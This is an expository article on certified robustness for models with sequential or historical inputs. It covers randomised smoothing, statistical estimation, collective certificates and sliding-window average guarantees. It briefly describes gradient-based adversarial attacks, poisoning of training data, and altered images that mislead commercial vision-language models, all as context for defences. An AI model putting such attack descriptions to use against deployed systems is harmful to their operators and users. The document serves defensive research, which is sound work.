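# Certified robustness for models that use sequential or historical inputs

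## Randomised smoothing and what a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that proves limits on how far changes to an input can change a model's output. Each such proof, called a robustness certificate, covers every input change up to a stated size, whatever method an attacker uses to find it. Researchers developed most certificates for image classifiers, which label each picture separately. Many other models depend on a sequence or on past records. For example, a speech recogniser reads the last second of sound, and a shop's recommender system learns from years of purchases. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) point out in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* that certificates for single inputs assume that inputs are independent and that an attack on one does not affect the predictions for the others. Neither assumption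 holds for a stream of correlated items. Certificates for streams and histories still use much of the mathematics developed for images, particularly randomised smoothing, which makes it possible to certify any model by adding random noise to its input.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model err. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention attacks on spam filters in 2004 and date the first effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. In a gradient-based attack, an attacker who knows the model's parameters computes how the model's error changes with each input value, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the error. Zhang, Peetathawatchai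 and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that slightly altered images still mislead recent commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Most defences are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against known attacks. The best established is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. A model that survives such tests may be robust, or it may be vulnerable to an attack nobody has developed yet. Past results favour the second explanation. Vassilev and colleagues describe one group of researchers that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen published defences.

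A certified defence replaces the test with a proof. The proof needs a measure of how much the input has changed. For images this is usually the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The certified radius is the largest size of change for which the proof shows that the prediction stays the same. Certificates are normally sound but incomplete, in the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). A positive answer guarantees a stable prediction, but a negative answer may mean that an attack exists or only that the method failed to rule one out.

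### Gaussian smoothing

Later work on randomised smoothing builds on the form given by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii than it allows.

The procedure starts from any classifier f, the base model, and a noise level σ. Take an input x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, run f on the result and record the class. The smoothed model g returns the class that f would return most often over all possible draws of the noise, in effect a vote among noisy copies of x. Write pA for the probability of the winning class and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

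R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The architecture, size and training of f do not appear in the formula, which is why the method carried over so easily to other kinds of model. However, the guarantee applies to g and not to the base model f, which may be as fragile as before.

Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.5, and f returns the winning class on 90% of the noisy copies. Then pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can alter the smoothed model's answer.

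### Why the radius holds

If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ but keeps its shape. The proof uses only the fact that f returns class A with probability pA on the original distribution, and from this derives the lowest probability with which f could return A on the shifted one.

This is equivalent to an old problem in statistics, deciding which of two distributions a single observation came from. Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, the best rule is to compare how likely the observation is under each distribution and apply a fixed threshold to the ratio. Applied to smoothing, the lemma identifies the worst possible base model. That model has to label a share pA of the original cloud as A, and it gives this label to points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of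 likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the half-space on one side labelled A and everything on the other side labelled something else.

The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. At worst, the attack moves the centre of the cloud straight towards it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, and the probability of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example above, a shift of 0.3 could lower the probability of A from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to one half. With more classes, the same argument also limits how much the runner-up's probability can rise, and the general formula gives the value of ‖δ‖ at which the two limits are equal.

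Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius is tight. For any shift longer than R, there is some base model with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than these two probabilities. A particular neural network is unlikely to be the worst-case half-space, and its smoothed version may be stable well beyond R, but pA and pB alone cannot prove this.

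The theorem holds for every base model, but it gives a useful radius only if the model classifies noisy inputs well. A network trained on clean pictures often fails on heavily noised ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise at the same σ during training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on noise training among the method's main practical weaknesses, because the training costs money, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and rules out certifying an unmodified off-the-shelf model. The original results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show that a larger σ permits larger radii but destroys more of the picture.

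Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. With noise of σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. Doubling the noise lowered ordinary accuracy to 57% and gave certified accuracies of 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. With σ = 1.00, ordinary accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was 12%. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. These results are from 2019 and later methods have improved on them, but the decline with growing radius is typical.

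### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues first runs the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many fall in that class. The count uses fresh copies because the class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its probability. From the count, the algorithm derives a lower confidence limit for pA, takes one minus this limit as an upper limit for pB, and puts both into the formula. If the lower limit is one half or less, it abstains.

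The confidence limit usually comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the smallest value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would still have a probability above α. The failure probability α is usually set to 0.001, so the procedure has at most one chance in a thousand of returning a radius within which the smoothed model is not stable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the interval is more conservative than necessary, because n samples allow only n + 1 different counts and therefore as many intervals. Adding some randomness to the interval removes the excess and gives slightly larger radii.

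In the worked example, estimating pA from samples reduces the certified radius. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies fall in the winning class, the lower limit for pA is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the radius is about 0.63.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same label, pA could still be slightly below one, and its lower limit is α^(1/n). The largest certifiable radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this is about 1.5σ with 100 samples, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000, so a thousand times as many samples makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. Because of this limit, plots of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero at a point that reflects the sample size more than the model.

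The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately, which matters for a model that predicts at every time step. A million certificates at α = 0.001 may include up to a thousand wrong ones on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), a work on certificates without sampling, considers even rates below 0.1% unacceptable where security demands an absolute guarantee, and adds that lowering the rate takes many more samples. But for inputs on which the noisy copies all agree, a much lower rate reduces the certified radius only slightly with the same number of samples. Dividing α by a million gives the whole run at most one chance in a thousand of containing any error, and at 100,000 samples it lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

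The number of model runs is a harder obstacle. In 2019, one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 images of the standard evaluation set at that speed would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Prediction without a certificate takes only about 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the smoothed model then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force abstentions by changing an input so that the vote is nearly even.

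Several recent methods reduce the computation needed. Voráček tests the samples as they arrive and stops once they show whether the input is robust at the required radius, with the same statistical guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote in one run, and correct for its errors with a safety margin measured on separate calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a substitute for the certificate that takes less computation. On ImageNet, at a small radius of 0.14, the substitute approved 56% of images with a single model run for the certification step, while ordinary smoothing approved 70% with about 2,000 runs.

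Both one-run methods weaken the guarantee. Ordinary smoothing gives a guarantee for the particular input, while the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues limits only the average rate of wrong approvals over future inputs. Both methods also require calibration data that represent the inputs met in use. Park and colleagues assume independent draws from the same distribution, and Zargarbashi and colleagues assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the clean inputs carries no information. Successive readings from a sensor or a market usually violate both assumptions, so neither method's guarantee extends to streams without further argument.

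### Total variation distance

Certificates for sequences often use total variation distance as a simpler measure of how much an attack can achieve. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a model's score always lies between 0 and 1, an attack cannot change the score's average over the noise by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the noisy input before and after the attack.

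For two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the event that separates them best is again a half-space, with its boundary midway between the centres. One cloud has probability Φ(d/2σ) of falling on a given side and the other has probability Φ(−d/2σ). The difference is

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 = erf(d/(2√2σ)),

where erf, the error function, is a rescaled form of Φ. A shift of one tenth of σ gives a distance of about 0.04, and a shift of a full σ gives about 0.38.

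This bound is looser than the Cohen radius when both apply. In the example with pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the winning class keeps its majority while the total variation distance stays below 0.4, which holds up to a shift of about 0.52 instead of 0.64. The bound is looser because it holds for every starting probability, and 0.9 is not the worst case. But it applies to any bounded score, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true region of an image, and the bounds for several items with independent noise can be added. Kumar and colleagues build their certificate for sliding-window models on these properties.

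### Certificates without noise

Bound propagation reaches a certificate by calculation alone, so the certificate has no failure probability. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values that an attacker could give each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit of the network could then take. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed attack can change the prediction. The ranges tend to grow because interval arithmetic treats each quantity as varying independently. For a value x between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Convex relaxation narrows the ranges by tracking linear relations between units, but it requires more computation. A related family of methods bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its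 output can change per unit of change in the input. *LipNeXt* extends that approach to models with billions of parameters. All these methods depend on the architecture in a way that smoothing does not, so a network that feeds its own state back into itself needs its own bounds.

### Two ways to depend on the past

A model can depend on past data through its inputs or through its training. For example, a forecaster might make each prediction of electricity demand from the last 24 hourly readings. An attacker who alters one of those readings changes the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as evasion, an attack on a trained model at the deployment stage. In a poisoning attack, which happens at the training stage, the attacker adds false readings to the archive that engineers use to fit the forecaster, and this changes the model's parameters.

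The relevant certificate depends on what the attacker can change. The Cohen certificate assumes a fixed base model and an attacker who can change only its input, so it gives no protection against corrupted training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same idea to training labels, adding noise to them instead of to the input. It treats training and prediction together as one function of those labels, so the certificate covers an attacker who changes some of them.

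In practice, the same record can be both an input at prediction time and training data. A false purchase in a customer's account changes the input a recommender system uses for that customer's next suggestions, and at the next retraining it becomes part of the data used to train the model for all customers. A certificate against evasion covers only the first effect.

### Certified robustness and security

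Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to the whole approach in *Position*, where they argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their central point is that the radius measures the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, although papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The model's current class may already be wrong, so an attacker who has moved an image deep into the region of a wrong class gets a certificate for the wrong answer too. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a useless classifier that returns the same class everywhere with a steady probability of 0.75, and so certifies every input.

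A certificate of a stable prediction, whether it comes from noise or from interval arithmetic, gives reliable information about an input if the defender knows a limit on the attack. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, the defender receives only the altered input, but if the attacker could move the clean input by at most r, the clean input lies within r of the received one. A certificate of radius r at the received input therefore guarantees the same prediction as on the clean input. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under such a limit, so they go too far in concluding that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information. Their remaining objections are that the prediction on the clean input may have been wrong anyway, and that a real attacker may not respect the limit.

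Another problem is that the limit applies to only one way of measuring size. Cullen and colleagues work out how a certificate in one norm translates into another, and the translated guarantee can be much weaker for high-dimensional inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 does not cover an attacker who changes every value by 1/255, a change nobody would see. It does not cover small rotations either. Every certificate has this weakness in some form because it must fix in advance the set of changes it covers.

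Their remaining objections vary in how widely they apply. They warn that certificates show attackers where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search, and they recommend restricting access to the radii. This applies to any certificate whose values leak, although an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii without a leak. Faulty code can also undermine any method, and they propose following the differential privacy community's example of open, audited software. The computation required depends on the method. Smoothing needs many runs, which can proceed in parallel and take no more memory than the model itself, while bound propagation typically needs a single pass but a lot of memory. They also object that researchers test mostly on a few image datasets, a habit of the field that better experiments would correct.

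Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards, so certificates produce what they call security theatre. They support this claim about users' behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies have sometimes used as advertising.

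## When one input affects many predictions

Kumar and colleagues identify two assumptions in certificates for single inputs, statistical independence and separate attacks. Photographs from different people usually meet both, but either can hold without the other. When a camera classifies its frames one at a time, successive frames look almost the same, yet altering one frame changes only one label. The spins of a roulette wheel are independent, but if a fraud detector reads the last 16 spins, one altered record enters 16 predictions.

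The certificate of Cohen and colleagues needs neither condition. Their theorem concerns one fixed input and every possible change to it, with no assumption about how inputs are distributed. The only random quantity is the noise, which the defender draws. For a stream, the defender treats the window as one long vector, so 16 readings from a six-channel sensor, for example, become a vector of 96 numbers. The defender then certifies this vector exactly like an image, which gives a radius for the whole window. This radius is valid however closely the window resembles the one before it, and even if the attacker altered earlier windows, because the model reads only the current window. Kumar and colleagues warn that a certificate derived for independent inputs may not hold for correlated ones. Their warning is right for claims about many predictions together, but too broad for the certificate of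 a single window.

### Limits per item and per window

The radius limits the change to the whole window, while a security requirement often limits the change to each item. If an attacker can change each of w items by up to ε, the window can change by up to √w·ε, because the squares of the changes add up. In the earlier example, σ = 0.5, 90% of noisy copies agree and the radius is 0.64. A limit of 0.2 per item allows a window of 16 items to change by √16 × 0.2 = 0.8, which exceeds the radius. The probability of the winning class could then fall from 0.9 to about 0.38, so the certificate no longer guarantees the prediction. A radius of 0.64 covers a per-item limit of at most 0.16 for 16 items and 0.064 for 100.

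A longer window may increase the radius, because a model that reads more items may recognise the class more reliably under the same noise or tolerate a larger σ. But the radius has to grow in proportion to √w to cover the same per-item limit.

Kumar and colleagues instead limit the average change per item over the whole stream. The attacker can then concentrate the changes at moments that matter, such as when a trading model decides to buy or sell. Suppose the attacker adds a spike of size 1.0 to every sixteenth item and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is 0.0625 per item, but each spike appears in 16 successive windows, so every full window contains one and moves by 1.0. If the attacker spread the same total change evenly across the items, each window would move by 0.25.

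| Attack on a stream with windows of 16 items | Average change per item | Change to each window | Within a radius of 0.64? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every item | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.0625 on every item | 0.0625 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1.0 on every sixteenth item | 0.0625 | 1.0 | No |

In general, no radius for a single window can protect against an attacker whose changes are limited only on average. An average change of 0.0625 over 10,000 items allows a total of 625, and the attacker may put all of it into one window. The defender therefore needs a reason to believe that the change within each window is also limited, such as the physical range of a sensor. Without such a reason, the defender can only limit how many predictions fail, rather than guarantee each one.

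### Confidence in many certificates at once

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately, so 10,000 certified predictions at α = 0.001 may include ten false certificates on average. The average is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but if the defender reuses noise for overlapping windows, errors can cluster, with none in most runs and hundreds in a few. To claim that all 10,000 certificates are correct, the defender needs a joint guarantee.

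In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) address this problem for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and so makes many thousands of predictions per image. One remedy they consider is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of predictions N, as in the earlier example of a million certificates. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also applies this correction to the parts of an image. The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, so it also works for overlapping windows. For a joint failure probability of 0.001 across 10,000 predictions, it sets α for each prediction to one in ten million.

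Fischer and colleagues say this correction requires a prohibitive amount of computation, because the procedure needs more samples to avoid abstaining. The number of extra samples depends on how close the votes are. For a given margin, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so an α of one in ten million takes about 2.3 times as many as one in a thousand. In the running example, if 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the stricter α reduces the radius from 0.56 to 0.50. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius stays at about 0.63.

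Predictions whose votes are nearly even make joint certification difficult. If every pixel must be certified, the joint radius is the smallest individual radius, and abstaining on one pixel means abstaining on the whole image. Fischer and colleagues therefore choose a threshold τ of at least one half and abstain on any pixel unless its leading class demonstrably exceeds τ. They certify the remaining pixels together at a single radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, up to 88% of pixels were both correct and certified. A monitoring system could use the same rule to abstain at ambiguous moments and still certify the rest of a recording.

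The operator of a live stream may not know N in advance. The allowance can then shrink with each prediction, for example to 6α/(π²i²) for the i-th prediction. These allowances add up to α even over an endless stream. With α = 0.001, the ten-thousandth prediction gets about 6 × 10⁻¹², which still reduces its radius only slightly if 100,000 noisy copies all agree. The defender has to draw fresh noise for every prediction, because an attacker might otherwise learn about the noise from earlier outputs and exploit it.

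### From test accuracy to future accuracy

Even if every certificate in a test recording is correct, certified accuracy predicts accuracy on future windows only if the test windows are representative of them. Independent sampling from a fixed distribution would ensure this, but time series depart from it in two ways. Successive observations resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent observations. Among 10,000 overlapping windows of 16 items, only about 625 share no items with one another. If the recording is only as informative as 625 independent tests, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 80% is 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.4. The process may also change after the test, and a longer recording made under the old conditions would not show how the model performs under the new ones.

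Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, address both problems for forecasters, in work presented at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They use "certificate" for an upper limit on the expected loss when nobody attacks the data, so their result is a generalisation bound and not a robustness certificate. Its starting point is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a model that draws its parameters at random from a learned distribution ρ. For m independent training observations and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

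expected loss ≤ average training loss + √(K/(2m)), with K = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ).

The bound fails with probability at most δ. The term KL(ρ‖π) measures how far training has moved ρ from a distribution π chosen beforehand.

For dependent data, Huang and colleagues compare each loss with its expected value given everything observed earlier. However strong the dependence, each difference averages zero given the past, so the running total is a martingale, the mathematical model of winnings in a fair game. Freedman's inequality limits how far such a total can stray from zero. The new bound replaces the square root above with √(2vK/m) + K/(3m), where v is the average variance of each loss given the past. A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most one quarter, so the leading term is never larger than for independent data. Dependence appears to loosen the bound very little because the bound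 now covers a different quantity, the expected loss along the history that actually occurred. Older bounds used mixing conditions, which describe how quickly dependence fades with time, but Huang and colleagues note that this rate is difficult to estimate.

Extending the bound from this history to new conditions adds two terms. The first is half the change in how much forecasts from different draws of ρ disagree, which the forecaster can estimate from the new inputs alone. The second, λ, covers changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and nobody can compute it before the outcomes arrive. Huang and colleagues omit λ from the version they calculate during use, so that version serves as a warning signal and a training objective but is not a guaranteed upper bound. They also state that it applies to a loss capped at 1 and does not bound the mean absolute or squared error of the forecasts.

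After the outcomes were known, they calculated the complete bound for four combinations of model and data, and it held in all four. The bounds for electricity transformer readings (1.09, compared with an actual capped loss of 0.99) and influenza rates (1.04, compared with 0.95) were vacuous, because the capped loss can never exceed 1. The two weather bounds, 0.80 and 0.93, were informative and fairly close to the actual losses of 0.72 and 0.84.

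In the forecasting experiments, a convolutional network trained on data from one transformer had a mean absolute error of 0.46 on later data from the same transformer and 2.51 on data from another. Huang and colleagues added a small correction layer that learns from outcomes as they arrive, which reduced the error on the other transformer to 0.53. In their main comparisons, the layer receives each outcome after one step, but a 96-hour forecast cannot be fully scored until 96 hours have passed. In a more realistic test, with a delay as long as the forecast horizon, the correction still helped on transformer data but increased the mean absolute error from 1.30 to 1.82 for influenza and from 0.97 to 1.07 for weather.

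A method can still work when its assumptions fail. Conformal prediction produces intervals meant to contain the true value with a chosen frequency, but its guarantee requires exchangeable data. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, consider this assumption fundamentally violated in time series, yet Barber and Pananjady (2026), in *Predictive inference for time series*, note that the method performs well there in practice. Measured certified accuracy may likewise be a good guide when the process is stable. Evidence of that stability has to come from knowledge of the process, because certificates for individual windows don't provide it.

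### One attack against all predictions

A shared input also constrains the attacker, who must find a single altered input that changes all the targeted predictions at once. A change that alters one prediction may not affect another. Certifying each prediction separately and counting the successes ignores this constraint, because it allows a different altered input for each prediction. A collective certificate instead gives a minimum number of predictions that will stay unchanged under any single altered input. This number is never smaller than the separate count and can be much larger.

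In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues developed such a certificate for graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a network, such as papers connected by citations. With two layers, a paper's label depends only on papers at most two links away. For each node n, an existing certificate supplies p_n, the smallest number of changes that it cannot rule out as a successful attack. The attacker can make a limited number of changes across the whole graph, and node n counts as lost only if at least p_n of them fall within its neighbourhood. An optimisation program finds the distribution of changes that loses the most nodes, and the number of nodes left is the certified number. To save time, Schuchardt and colleagues let the program use fractions of a change. This gives the attacker more freedom than in reality, so the certificate remains valid.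 For deletions of node attributes, such as the words recorded for a paper, the calculation took between 0.3 seconds and about six minutes, depending on the graph.

On Citeseer, a citation graph of 2,110 papers, the average certifiable radius for deleted attributes rose from 7.18 to 351.73 with a smoothing certificate, and the radius for added attributes rose from 17.12 to 971.36 with a certificate based on convex relaxation. These averages count changes across the whole graph and give more weight to budgets at which more nodes are certified, so they do not mean that a single paper's label can withstand 351 deletions in its neighbourhood. The model and its individual certificates are unchanged, and the gain comes entirely from no longer letting the attacker reuse the same budget many times. The gain disappears if the attacker can add links freely, since a new link can bring any node into any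 neighbourhood.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the collective and separate counts are equal when all predictions depend on the whole input and each has an ordinary radius. A radius gives no information about direction, so the certificates cannot rule out a single change of size ε that defeats every prediction with a radius below ε. The paper's method adds less noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a given output and more to the rest, so that each certificate reflects where its prediction is sensitive. In one segmentation test, separate certificates of this kind covered changes up to 0.45, and the collective calculation extended this to 1.15. But the method used 15 different noise distributions, and ordinary smoothing gave better results over most of the range when it could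 use the same total number of noisy images.

The same reasoning applies to poisoning, where the attacker must use one corrupted training set against all later predictions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) counts how many test predictions stay unchanged under any single choice of false training labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) sets one poisoning budget for a group of test inputs and treats each token position in generated text as a separate classification.

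Sliding-window models have the necessary locality because each item can affect at most w predictions. Suppose that each of 10,000 windows of 16 items has a radius of at least 0.64, and that the attacker's changes average at most 0.01 per item, or 100 in total. Separate counting certifies nothing, since a total change of 100 is enough to defeat any one window. To defeat a window, the attacker must make changes totalling at least 0.64 to its items. Each change counts towards at most 16 windows, so the totals for all the windows add up to at most 16 × 100 = 1,600. The attacker can therefore defeat at most 1,600/0.64 = 2,500 windows. At least 7,500 predictions remain unchanged, although nobody can say in advance which ones.

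At an average of 0.04 per item, the guarantee becomes vacuous because the attacker can place a spike of 0.64 in every window. The limit of 2,500 also holds against an attacker who alters the same item differently in each window, provided the average of 0.01 covers all the altered copies. Kumar and colleagues also use the fact that each item appears in at most w windows, but they bound average performance without first certifying a radius for any window.

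## Average guarantees over a stream with a sliding window

For many streaming models, overall accuracy matters more than any single answer. An activity tracker that misreads a few seconds of walking is still useful if it is right for most of the day. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify average performance over the whole stream and give no guarantee for individual predictions. They score the prediction at time step i with a number f_i between 0 and 1. The score can be 1 for a correct class and 0 for a wrong one, or it can be the overlap between a predicted and a true region in a camera image. Performance over t time steps is the average score,

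Z = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t)/t.

A certificate for Z gives only a lower bound on average quality, but it can do so even when no single window has a useful certified radius.

### Two kinds of attacker

In both versions of the problem, the attacker sits between the source of the data and the model, knows all the model's parameters and alters items on their way in. The first attacker changes each item x_i once, to x_i′, and every window that contains the item reads the same altered value. Tampering with a sensor would have this effect. The changes must satisfy

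[d(x₁, x₁′) + … + d(x_t, x_t′)]/t ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between items, usually the ℓ2 norm of their difference.

The second attacker can change an item separately in each window that contains it. This could happen if a device sends complete windows to a remote server, because each window carries its own copy of the item. The limit ε applies to the average change over all w copies of all t items. The first attacker is the special case in which all copies of an item receive the same change, so a guarantee against the second attacker also holds against the first.

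The average limit comes from an earlier theorem for separate images in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022). Unlike a fixed limit, it lets an attacker ignore inputs that the model already gets wrong, or that would need a very large change, and make larger changes to more vulnerable ones. In the 2022 setting, however, changing one input does not affect the prediction for another.

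### Swapping one item at a time

The defender adds independent noise to every item. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the noisy versions of two items a distance d apart. For Gaussian noise, this is the formula given earlier, ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)). The proof also requires ψ to be concave, meaning that each further unit of distance increases ψ by no more than the one before. The Gaussian formula is concave, and for any other noise, ψ can be a concave upper bound on the true curve.

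Take a window of three items, a, b and c, which the attacker changes to a′, b′ and c′. The proof goes from the clean window to the altered one in three steps:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c′) → (a, b′, c′) → (a′, b′, c′).

Each step alters the distribution of only one noisy item. After averaging over the noise on the other two, the score depends on that item alone and still lies between 0 and 1. Its expected value therefore changes by at most the total variation distance between the item's distributions before and after the step. Over all three steps, the expected score for the window changes by at most ψ(d_a) + ψ(d_b) + ψ(d_c), where d_a, d_b and d_c are the sizes of the changes to a, b and c.

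The next step adds these limits over all the predictions. An item appears in at most w windows, so its term appears at most w times, and the fall in average performance is at most w times the average of ψ(d_i) over the stream. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is no larger than its value at the average. Since the changes average at most ε, this gives the theorem,

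|Z − Z_ε| ≤ wψ(ε).

Here Z is the expected average score without an attack, and Z_ε is the lowest that any allowed attack can produce. For the second attacker, each item has w copies, and each copy enters only one window. The sum then runs over wt copies, and the same steps lead to the same formula.

The length of the stream cancels out of the limit because a longer stream gives the attacker a larger total budget but also more predictions to damage. This depends on the window, because if every prediction used the whole history, a change to the first item could affect all t predictions and the limit would grow with t, as it does in certificates for the total reward of reinforcement learning agents. Correlation between items does not affect the limit, for the same reason as in the certificate for a single window. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses the changes before the defender draws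 the noise, so covering an attacker who watches earlier outputs requires a further argument.

The theorem can give a useful guarantee where counting certified windows gives none. In the earlier example, the stream has 10,000 windows of 16 items, σ is 0.5 and the model is right on 90% of noisy copies of each window. When changes average 0.01 per item, counting guarantees that 7,500 predictions stay the same, while the theorem limits the fall in accuracy to 13 percentage points, so accuracy is at least 77%. When changes average 0.04, counting guarantees nothing, but the theorem still guarantees 39% accuracy. These guarantees aren't directly comparable, because counting applies to a model that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each window, while the theorem applies to one that classifies a single noisy copy. Before any attack, the vote would be right on every window in this example, and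 the single-copy model would be right 90% of the time.

### One noisy run per prediction

The model of Kumar and colleagues adds noise to the window once, runs the network once and returns the result, rather than taking a vote among many noisy copies. The theorem concerns the expected score of this procedure. Because the expected value of an average equals the average of the expected values, even when the outcomes depend on one another, the certificate doesn't require estimating the probabilities behind any particular prediction. It therefore adds almost nothing to the running time, which is important in high-frequency trading or autonomous driving.

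The drawback is that the noise makes predictions random. The same window can receive different labels in different runs, and average accuracy in a given run can fall below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. With fresh noise for each of 10,000 predictions, the shortfall is at most 1.9 percentage points with 99.9% probability. If consecutive two-item windows reuse the noise on their shared item, this bound rises to 2.6 points. For 100 predictions with fresh noise, it is 19 points, so the guarantee is of little use for short recordings.

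The certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues takes one run, but their method uses 50 more runs to choose the label. The certificate also assumes a separate limit on the change to each input, so it does not cover an attacker who changes some inputs less in order to change others beyond that limit.

The defender also needs a value for Z, from which to subtract wψ(ε). Kumar, Levine and colleagues estimated clean accuracy from 100,000 noisy samples and used the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. This took about 25 seconds for a small image classifier, and the same estimate works for all predictions. But the interval assumes that test inputs are independent, and overlapping windows from the same recording are not.

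*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measures how this overlap affects comparisons between activity classifiers. In simulations with two equally accurate classifiers, a standard test that should find a false difference 5% of the time did so 8.5% of the time when successive windows shared half their data, as they do for w = 2, and 16.9% of the time when they shared three-quarters. On two sets of recordings from body-worn sensors and phones, raising the overlap from zero to three-quarters produced almost four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information.

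How the estimate will be used matters even more. Shi and colleagues simulated differences between people and asked which classifier would be better for a new person. The standard test found false differences 72.4% of the time, while a test that gave each person equal weight did so 5.5% of the time. A defender who certifies an activity recogniser for future users should therefore estimate Z from variation between people. The theorem only limits the difference between a clean stream and an altered version of the same stream, so it cannot correct an estimate of Z that is already too high.

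The theorem bounds the difference in both directions, so it can also be used in reverse. An operator who learns the right answers afterwards can measure accuracy on a stream that may have been attacked, then subtract wψ(ε) to get a lower bound on what accuracy would have been without the attack. Kumar, Levine and colleagues used their theorem this way on images altered to make them useless for training.

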